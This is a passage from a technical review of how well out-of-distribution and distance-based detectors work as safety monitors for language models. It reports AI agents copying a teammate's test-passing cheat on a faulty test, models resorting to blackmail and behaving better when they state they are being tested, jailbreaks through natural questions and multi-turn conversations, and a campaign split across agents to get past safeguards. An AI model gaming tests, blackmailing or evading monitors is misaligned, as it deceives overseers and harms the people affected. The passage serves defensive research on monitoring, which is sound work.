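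One success in 1,000 tries is a lenient standard, especially because another language model judged the responses, and it marked about 11% of safe responses as unsafe in a comparison with human labels. When Addepalli and colleagues required at least ten successful questions per request, the number of requests that met the standard fell to between 50 and 68 of the 100. On average, 19 to 45 of every 1,000 questions succeeded. These models handled most natural questions on dangerous subjects safely, but they failed often enough that a persistent user would soon find a question that worked.

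The successful questions were nearly as familiar as the original requests by one measure. Addepalli and colleagues used a language model to calculate the log-probability of the least probable five-word stretch in each prompt. The average was −48 for the original requests and −55 for the successful questions, compared with −145 and −368 for two attacks that add meaningless strings of text. A detector that looks for improbable wording should easily catch the meaningless strings, but it would have little basis for flagging the questions.

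The questions were less familiar when measured by how close they were in meaning to the original request. The success rate on GPT-3.5 fell as the researchers required a closer match, though it was still near 80% at a similarity of 0.7, where 1 means identical. Part of that fall may have occurred because a stricter requirement leaves fewer questions to try. Still, the result is some evidence that distance in meaning tracks failure better than improbable wording does.

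Ren and colleagues found the same weakness in longer conversations. Their method approaches a harmful subject over as many as five messages, each of which looks innocent. It succeeded on 60% to 85.5% of requests with the same five models that had resisted every translated request. The comparison is not entirely even, because the method used up to three conversations per request and could adjust its messages when the model refused. A conversation steered this way may also be unusual as a whole, even when no single message is. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and later safety training may have fixed these particular weaknesses.

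### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

Some failures move to the other row of the table when the reference set changes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the faulty test.

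When agents worked alone, 7% broke this rule. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record, which listed each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated. After agents saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, although the model's weights and the rule against cheating had not changed.

If the reference set consists of honest teamwork, a record containing an accepted cheat is unusual, so these agents are giving unsafe responses to unusual inputs. This is true only while cheats are rare. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each containing one planted agent that cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three further rounds. If a developer updated the reference set with traffic from such a network, the detector would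 treat the cheats as normal, and the same behaviour would count as a failure on familiar inputs.

Even at the start, a safe record and a dangerous one can differ very little. Adding one line, which said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents also cheated without any example to copy. When the instructions included one sentence that would be normal in any programming task, saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated.

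A detector's input would also need to include earlier parts of the conversation. Vaid gave some agents a second problem with an empty record, in the same conversation as the first. Of the agents whose first record showed an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. A score based only on the second problem would be the same for both groups.

### A model's scope and its training distribution

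Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give the distinction between unusual inputs and failures an exact form for classifiers. Let *f* be a trained model and Ω(*x*) the right answer for input *x*. The model's scope is the set of inputs that it gets right:

D<sub>*f*</sub> = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) }

An ideal safety monitor would raise an alarm exactly when *x* lies outside the model's scope D<sub>*f*</sub>, a task Guérin and colleagues call out-of-model-scope detection. An ideal OOD detector would raise an alarm exactly when *x* lies outside D<sub>ID</sub>, the set of inputs from the training distribution. D<sub>*f*</sub> changes with the model's architecture and weights, while D<sub>ID</sub> depends only on the data.

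For a language model, the condition *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) means that the response meets the standards of the alignment training, which many different responses can do. The edge of the scope is also less sharp, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. GPT-4o refused all 100 JailbreakBench requests when it always chose its most probable next token. With some randomness and 100 tries at each request, it gave a harmful response to three of the requests.

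Several results for language models confirm that the scope depends on the model. In Vaid's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats as the other models, and in all 84 cases it reported the faulty test instead of cheating. Kutasov and colleagues trained two versions of a model on the same prompts about users' ethical dilemmas, but for one version they had Claude rewrite the responses to fit its constitution better. That version misbehaved in about 1% of the agent tests, compared with 19% for the other version.

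Guérin and colleagues then tested how well a perfect OOD detector would find errors. They used three standard image collections as familiar data and paired each with nine kinds of OOD data. Three kinds contained new types of object, three contained familiar images that the researchers had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial images, with tiny changes designed to fool the classifier. They ran two network architectures on the resulting 27 datasets. Because they knew where every image came from, they could simulate a detector that flags all the OOD images and no others.

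Even when the OOD images showed new kinds of object, this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in the median case. The errors it missed were all on familiar images, which by definition it never flags. It missed a larger share when the OOD images were altered or adversarial, because the classifier labelled many of those correctly and errors on familiar images made up more of the total. Its alarms were also less reliable there, since many were for images the classifier had labelled correctly. On one collection, a network labelled 80% of the images correctly at one level of added brightness but only 38% at a higher level, and there is no obvious point between the two at which the images become OOD.

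OOD detection does best on new kinds of objects, but this result does not carry over well to chat models. A classifier has no right label for a new kind of object, so every alarm about one is correct. But a chat model can respond properly to a task it has never seen, for instance by saying that it cannot help. This makes it closer to a classifier given altered images, on which the perfect detector did worse.

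Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, and the ranking changed when they scored the detectors on finding errors instead of OOD images. A detector called Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but its OOD detection results did not indicate this. A developer who chooses a safety monitor by its published OOD scores may therefore choose the wrong one.

They suggest fitting the detector only on training examples that the model gets right, which takes little extra work. This raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% in their tests with Outside-the-Box, with almost no loss of precision. For a language model, the equivalent would be to keep known alignment failures out of the reference set. The gain on images was small, but it might be larger for data like Vaid's, where failures can become common.

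### How far distribution shift explains failures

Plaut (2026), in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that distribution shift causes many safety failures. In a simplified version of the argument, he assumes that an AI system behaved acceptably in training, since otherwise its developer would not have deployed it. If the system then does something harmful in deployment, the likely cause is some difference between training and deployment.

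Plaut extends this to deception. A model might behave well under supervision and badly without it, and he counts the change from supervised to unsupervised as a distribution shift. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests, a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) points out that models can also generalize wrongly for many reasons besides deception, and that researchers have repeatedly failed to foresee how.

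Plaut doubts that better training can remove the problem, because training data leave some questions open. He imagines a robot that learns to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and later finds a vase there. Its training does not indicate whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) generalizes the point with an invented word, "saferous", which means safe while a condition *E* holds and dangerous otherwise. *E* can be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding in deployment. Every safe response in the training data is also saferous, so the data cannot show which of the two the model has learned. A detector would help only if its score responded to *E*, and nobody knows in advance what *E* is.

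Plaut grants several exceptions. A problem may already have existed in training, and the developers either missed it or accepted it. Several agents may cause harm by interacting, even if each behaves safely on its own. Privacy problems also seem largely unrelated to distribution shift.

The agents that resorted to blackmail and GPT-3.5's failure in rare languages both fit his argument well. GPT-4o's sycophancy falls under his first exception, because the faulty behaviour was present before the release and the tests missed it. The copied cheats fit the main argument better than the exception for harm from interacting agents, because Vaid's agents each broke an explicit rule. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a closer match for that exception, in which a hacking group split a cyber campaign into parts and gave them to separate agents to get past the safeguards.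 Each part could look like ordinary work, so a detector that scores one agent at a time might find nothing unusual.

It is harder to say whether the natural questions used by Addepalli and colleagues are a distribution shift. The researchers describe them both as typical of the prompts models receive in use and as a minor shift from the prompts in safety training. If a shift that small counts, Plaut's argument covers these failures too, but then it gives little support to detectors, which can only act on a shift they can measure. A broader definition of distribution shift explains more failures, but a detector is likely to catch a smaller share of them.

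He also infers distribution shift from failures. But even if most failures happen on unusual inputs (a high P(unusual | failure)), most unusual inputs may cause no failure (a low P(failure | unusual)). A warning system needs P(failure | unusual) to be high, and the results with translated requests show how low it can be.

Experiments by Plaut and his collaborators show that a detector can miss a shift that causes failure. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learns to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor when a detector raised an alarm. More sophisticated out-of-distribution detectors did no better than asking for help at random. Plaut suspects that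 moving a small coin is a subtler change than the ones these methods were designed to detect.

Two simple rules did best. In the first, the agent asked for help when it gave no action a high probability. In the second, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it would probably have asked by the time it had spent a long time on a level. Plaut notes that the second rule works only because running to the wall does no harm in the game. An agent with a dangerous mistaken goal might cause harm before it asked for help.

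### When a shift signal warns of failure

The table gives an exact condition. Let *a* be the number of unusual inputs that get unsafe responses and *b* the number that get safe ones. Let *c* and *d* be the same two numbers for familiar inputs. A signal that an input is unusual warns of failure if unusual inputs fail more often than familiar ones:

*a* / (*a* + *b*) > *c* / (*c* + *d*), which is the same as *ad* > *bc*

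In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 conversations are unusual. The detector flags exactly those 200, and 10 of them are failures. The other 9,800 conversations are familiar and include 49 failures. The failure rate is 5% for flagged conversations and 0.5% for the rest, so a flagged conversation is ten times as likely to be a failure, and the condition holds easily. But the detector catches only 10 of the 59 failures, or 17%, because most failures occur in the much larger group of familiar conversations. The share of failures caught, *a* / (*a* + *c*), therefore needs checking separately.

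Now suppose the developer improves the safety training, and only 1 of the 200 unusual conversations fails. The same detector still separates OOD from ID data perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But the unusual conversations now fail 0.5% of the time, the same rate as familiar ones, so an alarm no longer helps predict whether a response is unsafe.

Whether the condition holds therefore depends on both the detector and the model. It holds when the detector responds to the differences that the model's safety training fails to generalize across, such as, in Claude 4's case, the difference between chat and agentic work. A developer can check this only by comparing failure rates on flagged and unflagged conversations, and has to repeat the comparison whenever the model or the reference set changes.

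## Detectors that measure distance between internal features

One large family of detectors measures the distance between a neural network's internal representation of a text and its representations of a reference set. A trained network tends to represent similar texts with similar numbers, so a text with an unfamiliar meaning may lie far from the reference set even if it uses familiar words.

### From a text to a point

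A transformer computes numbers for each token at each layer, and researchers call these numbers hidden activations or features. A detector needs one list of numbers for the whole text, called an embedding. An embedding with *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and *d* is often several thousand in current language models.

Detectors differ in how they get one embedding from a text's many tokens. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) averages the activations of all the tokens in the second-to-last layer. Other detectors use a single token. In models such as Llama and Gemma, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token can reflect the whole text. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) uses RoBERTa, an older model that reads in both directions, and takes the activations of a special token at the start of each text. The choice affected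 results when Feng and colleagues combined a distance detector with a guard model. The pair caught 44.8% of alignment failures using the last token and 39.3% using the average.

The features can come from a model other than the one that answers the user. Feng and colleagues take them from the guard model, and other systems use a sentence encoder, a network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings.

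### The Mahalanobis detector

The best-known distance detector uses a measure that the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published in 1936. It works in five steps:

1. Choose a network, a layer and a way to turn the token activations into one embedding, *h*(*x*).
2. Compute the embedding of every text in the reference set.
3. Calculate the mean μ of these embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together.
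4. Score each new text by its distance from the mean, adjusted for this variation.
5. Set the threshold using safe texts that played no part in step 3, for example at the score that 1% of them exceed.

The score in step 4 is:

*S*(*x*) = √[ (*h*(*x*) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − μ) ]

Take an embedding with only two features, both with mean 0. The first has variance 4, the second has variance 0.25, and they vary independently. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean by ruler, but the formula divides each squared difference by the variance of its feature:

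- (2, 0) scores √(2²/4 + 0²/0.25) = √1 = 1
- (0, 2) scores √(0²/4 + 2²/0.25) = √16 = 4

A value of 2 is ordinary for the first feature, where it is one standard deviation from the mean, but very rare for the second, where it is four.

The covariance matrix also accounts for features that move together. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they are usually high or low at the same time. The point (1, 1) then scores about 1.1, while (1, −1) scores about 3.2 because its combination of values is unusual, even though neither value is unusual alone.

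This adjustment can make a large difference. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Plain distance from the mean separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.733, while Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944.

A raw score means little without a threshold, because the squared distances of the reference points average about *d*, the number of features. A network with thousands of features therefore gives large scores even to normal text. Feng and colleagues report typical distances of 50 to 100.

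If the reference data fall into classes, the usual detector calculates a mean for each class and uses an input's distance to the nearest mean. *AdaptiveGuard* has one mean for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts. It treats a prompt as OOD only if it is far from both, so it does not flag a familiar kind of harmful prompt as OOD.

The method works best when the embeddings of each class form a single cloud with a roughly normal distribution, which *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) calls a strong assumption. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found one common way image classifiers violate it. The length of an embedding (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) can vary a lot, even within a class, and the Mahalanobis distance varies partly with it. Dividing each embedding by its length before fitting the detector consistently improved detection.

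### Relative distance and nearest neighbours

Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance from the first:

*S*<sub>rel</sub>(*x*) = *M*(*x*) − *M*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)

Here *M* is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the reference data, or to the nearest class within them, and *M*<sub>0</sub> is the squared distance to a broader background distribution. In a classifier, the background is usually all the classes pooled together. A feature that varies similarly in the reference data and the background adds about the same amount to both distances, so its contributions cancel out. The remainder should come from features that make the reference data distinctive.

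Nearest-neighbour detectors drop the assumption about the shape of the data. They store every reference embedding, scale each one to length 1, and measure the distance from the new embedding *z* to its *k*-th nearest stored neighbour *z*<sub>k</sub>:

*S*<sub>kNN</sub>(*x*) = ‖ *z* − *z*<sub>k</sub> ‖

If the reference set contains recipes and computer code that form two separate clusters, a single mean fitted to both lies in the empty space between them. A Mahalanobis detector gives its lowest score to a text located at that mean. A nearest-neighbour detector gives the same text a high score because no reference text is close to it, but the system has to store the reference set and search it for every new input.

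### What fine-tuning does to the features

Fine-tuning changes a model's internal features, which can help or hurt detection. Uppaal and colleagues compared the pretrained RoBERTa with versions they had fine-tuned to classify the reference texts. When the reference set was the 20 Newsgroups forum posts, Mahalanobis distance on the pretrained features separated them almost perfectly from all seven other datasets, with an AUROC of at least 0.990. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the forum posts, the detector missed no texts from RTE, one of the seven datasets, when it used the pretrained features, but missed 24.8% when it used the best fine-tuned version.

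The ranking reversed when the new texts came from the same source as the reference set. Uppaal and colleagues divided a collection of news items by category, used some categories as the reference set and tried to detect the others:

| Features | Mahalanobis AUROC | Nearest-neighbour AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.550 | 0.816 |
| Fine-tuned to classify the news | 0.877 | 0.925 |

Uppaal and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining groups texts by domain. Forum posts form one cluster and news another, so a text from a different domain is easy to detect. Fine-tuning on forum topics splits the forum cluster into one cluster per topic, and texts from other domains end up in the gaps between them. News items on new subjects, however, start out inside the single news cluster and can be detected only after fine-tuning separates the subjects. In the cross-domain tests, detection got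 worse as fine-tuning continued, while the classifier's accuracy rose, so they suggest stopping fine-tuning early.

The news test is closer to the safety problem, because many harmful requests are near-OOD. Feng and colleagues' detector also worked better on the features of a model fine-tuned to recognize unsafe conversations than on those of the pretrained model. With the pretrained model's features, the combined monitor caught 39.4% of failures.

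Training that makes a network more accurate at its main task does not reliably give it better features for detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one image network, trained on the same photographs in different ways. Average detection improved with the network's accuracy up to the standard version's 76%, then declined slightly among the more accurate versions. Some techniques that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, compress the features and make those of ID and OOD images overlap more. Scores based on the geometry or statistics of the features were comparatively stable. Even so, a mean and covariance fitted to one version of a network do not describe the next, so a developer who uses a model's own activations has to refit the detector after each round of training.

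### Missing features and irrelevant ones

A distance detector can fail because the features do not capture the relevant difference, or because they capture it along with hundreds of irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues measured both problems in four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using three sets of out-of-distribution (OOD) images.

To study the problem of missing features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD examples. They call it an oracle because a real detector never has the OOD examples in advance. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two. They treat its remaining error as a lower limit on the error of any detector that uses the same features. The experiment establishes this limit only for linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might find differences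 that the oracle missed.

Irrelevant features make OOD inputs harder to detect because each one adds noise to the distance. If the *d* features are independent and normally distributed, the squared distance of an in-distribution input has a standard deviation of √(2*d*). Suppose an OOD input differs from the reference data by four standard deviations in one feature and not at all in the others. This adds 16 to its squared distance on average. With 32 features, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 8, so the difference is easy to detect. With 2,048 features, it is 64, and the difference is almost undetectable.

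To estimate this loss, Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, on ID and OOD features together. They then kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 leading directions, whichever gave the best result. With this help, which it would not normally have, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average.

A developer cannot use this method without knowing what the OOD data will look like. The 32 directions that helped one classifier detect photographs of new kinds of objects made it worse at detecting textures and pictures of wildlife. Relative Mahalanobis distance did not solve the problem either, because only ID data is used to determine relevance.

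The covariance adjustment can worsen detection. Using features from one of the classifiers, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into ordinary distance. Detection improved at every step, the opposite of Ganguly and colleagues' result with toxic text. The adjustment gives most weight to directions in which the reference data hardly vary, so it helps when OOD data differ from the reference data in those directions and hurts when they differ in others.

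These errors shrank only slowly as models grew. The largest model that Li and colleagues tested was trained on an internet-scale collection of images, and its oracle still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on the photographs of new objects. The size of the two errors in language models is an open question, but a developer of a safety monitor also doesn't know which features the next failure will affect.

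### Trust The Typical

Ganguly and colleagues propose T3, a detector that measures a prompt's safety by its closeness to normal use. They argue that ordinary requests, though varied, occupy a fairly concentrated region of embedding space, and that attacks must leave this region to exploit a model's weaknesses. If so, a detector fitted only to safe prompts could catch previously unseen attacks.

In a space with many dimensions, this region is a shell around the mean, not a ball. If a text has 1,024 independent features with variance 1, its distance from the mean is about 32, and nearly all texts fall between 30 and 34. Ganguly and colleagues found that the embeddings of 10,000 safe texts follow this pattern closely. A text at a distance of 5 would be extremely unusual, but a Mahalanobis detector would rate it as very normal.

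T3 instead uses measures based on which texts are neighbours. It passes each prompt through three sentence encoders and calculates four of these measures for each encoder. A prompt's neighbourhood is a ball centred on that prompt. For a safe reference prompt, the ball extends to the *k*-th nearest other reference prompt. For a new prompt, it extends to the *k*-th nearest other new prompt in the same batch.

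| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Precision | Whether the new prompt lies in the neighbourhood of at least one reference prompt |
| Density | How many reference neighbourhoods contain the new prompt, as a scaled count |
| Recall | The share of reference prompts that lie in the new prompt's neighbourhood |
| Coverage | Whether the new prompt's neighbourhood contains any reference prompt |

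Precision and recall here do not mean what they usually mean in tests of detectors. Computing each of the four measures with each of the three encoders gives 12 numbers per prompt. The last step fits a density model to the safe prompts' numbers and flags new prompts whose numbers are improbable, whether too high or too low. Ganguly and colleagues tried two such models, a Gaussian mixture and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the normal data.

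For example, suppose the reference prompts lie at 10, 12, 15 and 19 on a line, *k* is 1, and the batch contains new prompts at 13, 30 and 31. The prompt at 13 lies in the neighbourhoods of 12 and 15, so its precision is 1. The prompt at 30 lies in no reference neighbourhood, and its own neighbourhood, which reaches only to 31, contains no reference prompt, so all four of its measures are 0.

Removing the prompt at 31 makes the one at 13 the nearest other new prompt to 30, so the neighbourhood of 30 grows to a radius of 17 and includes the reference prompts at 15 and 19. The recall of the prompt at 30 rises from 0 to 0.5 and its coverage from 0 to 1, although the prompt itself has not changed.

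Most of T3's performance depends on recall and coverage, the two measures that change with the batch. In a test on several benchmarks, at a threshold that accepted 95% of safe texts, T3 missed about 20–35% of harmful ones when it used only precision and density, and at most 4% when it used only recall and coverage. Benchmarks supply hundreds or thousands of harmful prompts from one source, which are likely to be each other's nearest neighbours. Harmful prompts are rare in real traffic, so a harmful prompt's nearest neighbours would mostly be harmless, and its neighbourhood might well contain safe reference prompts. Ganguly and colleagues prove that the expected recall of a safe prompt is *k*/*n* for a batch of *n* prompts, so even the normal value depends on batch size.

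### Results on toxic text, attacks and over-refusal

In the main tests, Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to about 40,000 safe prompts from public instruction and chat datasets. The table gives results for both density models on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | AUROC, mixture | AUROC, SVM | FPR@95, mixture | FPR@95, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toxic text* | | | | |
| OffensEval | 0.989 | 0.994 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
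| Davidson | 0.987 | 0.991 | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Civil Comments | 0.925 | 0.968 | 20.8% | 17.2% |
| *Harmful requests and jailbreaks* | | | | |
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.958 | 15.8% | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 0.862 | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.758 | 0.810 | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 | 0.759 | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.608 | 78.5% | 87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 81.4% | 87.6% |
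| *Over-refusal* | | | | |
| OR-Bench | 0.911 | 0.934 | 22.2% | 25.2% |

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 as the usual false-alarm rate, but their figures do not fit that definition. In a separate test with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts, they report 4.35%, which is 2 of the 46 harmful prompts and does not match any whole number of safe ones. The 15.8% they report for AdvBench likewise matches 82 of its 520 harmful prompts. The column therefore seems to show the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones.

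On this reading, T3 catches 98% of OffensEval's toxic texts but only 12–19% of the XSTest prompts, at a false positive rate of 5%. Feng and colleagues allow a false positive rate of only 1%.

The paper claims state-of-the-art results on 18 benchmarks. This is nearly true for toxic text, where T3 had the highest AUROC on five of six sets and Perspective, a commercial service that scores the toxicity of comments, was slightly better on Civil Comments. On attacks, a guard model or a commercial moderation service had a higher AUROC than either version of T3 on four of the six sets. The guard model DuoGuard reached 0.842 on XSTest, which consists of short, plainly worded questions. A harmful question worded this way may have quite typical encoder features.

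Older distance detectors did much worse in the same tests. Plain Mahalanobis distance scored 0.62 to 0.73 on toxic text and below 0.5, worse than guessing, on five of the six attack sets. The comparison with relative Mahalanobis distance is less informative. Ganguly and colleagues had no classes, so they compared a random subset of the safe prompts with the full set, which should have a nearly identical distribution.

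### Harm or a change of source?

In most of these tests, the safe and harmful examples come from different sources. The safe ones are instructions and questions written for a chat assistant, while the toxic texts in Davidson, OffensEval and a third set, HatEval, are tweets. A detector that only distinguished tweets from instructions would do very well, even if it picked up nothing about hate or abuse. All three collections also include inoffensive tweets, and using those as the safe examples would have been a fairer test.

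The same problem affects T3's results in specialized fields. T3 detected violations of policies about code and human resources with an AUROC above 0.99, without training on those fields. But the safe examples were again general prompts, not harmless questions about code or staff. Another experiment by Ganguly and colleagues shows that a change of subject alone can be enough for detectors to tell texts apart. When they used mathematics problems as the reference set, nearly every detector, old or new, could separate them from harmless texts about philosophy, literature or cooking.

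They also report that T3 works in more than 14 languages. With the SVM, its AUROC on one set of toxic prompts stayed between 0.977 and 0.982 in all 14 languages tested. However, the safe examples came from OpenAssistant, a separate collection of chats, and the paper gives no results for harmless text in each language. The stable scores could therefore mean that T3 recognizes harm in any language or that it flags nearly everything unlike its reference chats. The second explanation is plausible because a monitor that used Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of Feng and colleagues' safe conversations in Swahili.

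OR-Bench offers better evidence, because both kinds of prompt come from the same benchmark. It contains safe prompts on sensitive subjects, which models often refuse by mistake, and toxic prompts that they should refuse. Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 3,500 of the safe prompts, then tested it on 1,500 other safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. T3 reached an AUROC of up to 0.934, which suggests that it can separate harmful from harmless prompts on similar subjects if the developer has thousands of safe examples of the same kind. DuoGuard reached 0.931 without being fitted to these prompts.

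Ganguly and colleagues also tested on HH-RLHF, a set of response pairs in which human raters preferred one response to the other. The preferred responses served as the reference set, and the task was to detect the rejected ones. T3 and every other method scored about 0.5. The test is hard and doesn't quite measure harm detection, since a rejected response may only be less helpful, and some preferred responses contain long lists of profanities. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that T3 needs a carefully chosen reference set and fails where safe and harmful texts overlap.

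T3 did much better on attacks disguised as a student's questions, with an AUROC of 0.98. But the test included only 46 of these attacks, all made by one method, and the safe prompts came from a different collection.

The model's response can supply information that the prompt lacks. Tint (2025), in *PROOD*, gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a child, which might be a violent request or a question about stopping a child process on a computer. The answer usually makes clear which it was. PROOD joins the embeddings of the prompt and the response into one list *Z* and fits two normal distributions, one to examples of a named problem such as "harmful or illegal" and one to examples without it. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio between them:

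Λ(*Z*) = log [ *p*<sub>+</sub>(*Z*) / *p*<sub>−</sub>(*Z*) ]

A language model writes the training examples, 200 of each kind. That is too few to estimate a full covariance matrix, which would have millions of entries, so PROOD keeps only the variance of each feature and the covariance between matching features of the prompt and the response. Because PROOD needs a description of the problem in advance, it is closer to a guard model than to a detector trained only on normal data.

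On AdvBench, PROOD reached an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.821 for an earlier detector that Tint adapted to prompts. The safe prompts in this test came from a different dataset, so the difference in source may again explain part of the result. On OR-Bench, where the safe and unsafe prompts came from the same source, PROOD's F1 score (an average of precision and recall) was 0.927, only slightly above the 0.911 GPT-4 achieved when asked to classify the prompts.

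### When harmful text looks more typical

In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) removed two of these confounds by taking normal and anomalous texts from the same collection and matching them by length. One score, adapted from earlier work, separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but its AUROC was only 0.530 among messages of similar length.

Saghir then tested a Mahalanobis distance based on nine features that summarize how a small language model's activations change from layer to layer. The reference set contained only normal texts. The table compares this distance with a linear classifier that used the same features but was trained on labelled examples of both kinds. All results are for held-out, length-matched texts.

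| Texts to detect | Labelled classifier | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat prompts | 0.656 | 0.457 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.644 | 0.444 |
| Ironic tweets | 0.614 | 0.435 |

The features contained a little information about toxicity, but toxic texts tended to get slightly lower distance scores than other texts. A reviewer who started with the highest scores would therefore reach the toxic texts slightly later than by picking at random. The evidence for this reversal is weak for the chat prompts, because the margin of error includes 0.5. A separate test on Civil Comments, for which Saghir fixed the method in advance, gave 0.467 with a margin of error that excludes 0.5.

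The reversal is surprising at first because the *average* toxic text was farther from the reference mean than the average normal text. Saghir explains it by splitting a group's mean squared distance into two parts. For a group with centre ν and covariance *C*, and with *P* standing for the inverse covariance of the reference set:

mean squared distance = (ν − μ)ᵀ*P*(ν − μ) + tr(*PC*)

The first part measures the distance from the group's centre to the reference mean, and the second measures how widely the group is spread around its own centre. Suppose a single feature has a reference mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Normal texts centred on 0 have a mean squared distance of 0 + 1 = 1. Toxic texts centred on 0.5 with a variance of 0.5 have a mean squared distance of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The toxic texts are closer on average, even though their centre is farther away, because they resemble each other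 more than normal texts do. This may also be why Mahalanobis distance did so badly on Ganguly and colleagues' attack sets, since many prompts in sets such as AdvBench are short instructions of the same type.

To test the explanation, Saghir stretched the toxic group in feature space, without moving its centre, until its spread matched the normal group's. The AUROC rose from 0.457 to 0.572 for the chat prompts and from 0.444 to 0.545 for the hateful tweets. Spam already had a wider spread than the normal group, and matching the spreads lowered its AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636.

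The distance did change in the expected direction for spam and, in most tests, for jailbreak prompts. Reversing the score would therefore improve detection of toxic text but worsen detection of spam and jailbreak prompts. Deciding whether to reverse it for each kind of text requires labelled examples of that kind, and an OOD detector is attractive mainly because it should work without them.

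## Detectors that measure how likely the text is

The negative log density of a normal distribution fitted to the reference embeddings equals half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the most distant texts are also the least likely under that distribution. Another family of detectors uses the probability that a language model assigns to the text itself, without computing a distance between embeddings.

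### From token probabilities to perplexity

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Let p(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub><t</sub>) be the probability of the token that actually follows, given all the tokens before it. The probability of a text of *T* tokens is the product of these numbers:

p(*x*) = p(*x*<sub>1</sub>) × p(*x*<sub>2</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>) × … × p(*x*<sub>T</sub> | *x*<sub><T</sub>)

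The product shrinks with every token, so detectors usually take the negative logarithm of each probability and average the results. This gives the mean negative log-likelihood:

*L*(*x*) = −(1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> log p(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub><t</sub>)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with a probability of one half adds 0.7 nats to the sum, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean:

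PPL(*x*) = exp( *L*(*x*) )

A perplexity of 8 means the text's tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity and *L* always rank texts in the same order, so they have the same AUROC.

A detector can also score how unlikely one part of a text is given the rest. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) uses this to look for cyberattacks in computer logs. A model trained on normal logs scores each new entry given the entries before it, so an entry that would be ordinary elsewhere can get a high score if it appears at an unusual point in the log. In a chat, the equivalent is the perplexity of the response given the prompt.

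### Which model supplies the probabilities

The choice of model changes what a high score means. A base model, which has had only pretraining, gives high perplexity to text that is unlike human writing in general. Its training data contains many threats and fraudulent emails, so a fluent one does not get a high score.

Scoring text with the deployed model takes the least extra compute, because the model already computes these probabilities as it runs, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out. This works for prompts but is less informative about responses. The model generates responses by picking tokens to which it assigns high probability, so they usually have low perplexity, whether they are safe or not.

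Feng and colleagues instead fine-tune a base model to predict whole safe conversations, including the user's messages, and use that model only for scoring. A conversation scores high when this model predicts it poorly. This method comes closest to comparing a conversation with a reference set, but the comparison is imperfect. Fine-tuning does not erase what the model learned in pretraining, so it can still predict many kinds of fluent text that the safe conversations lacked.

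### How an average hides a few strange tokens

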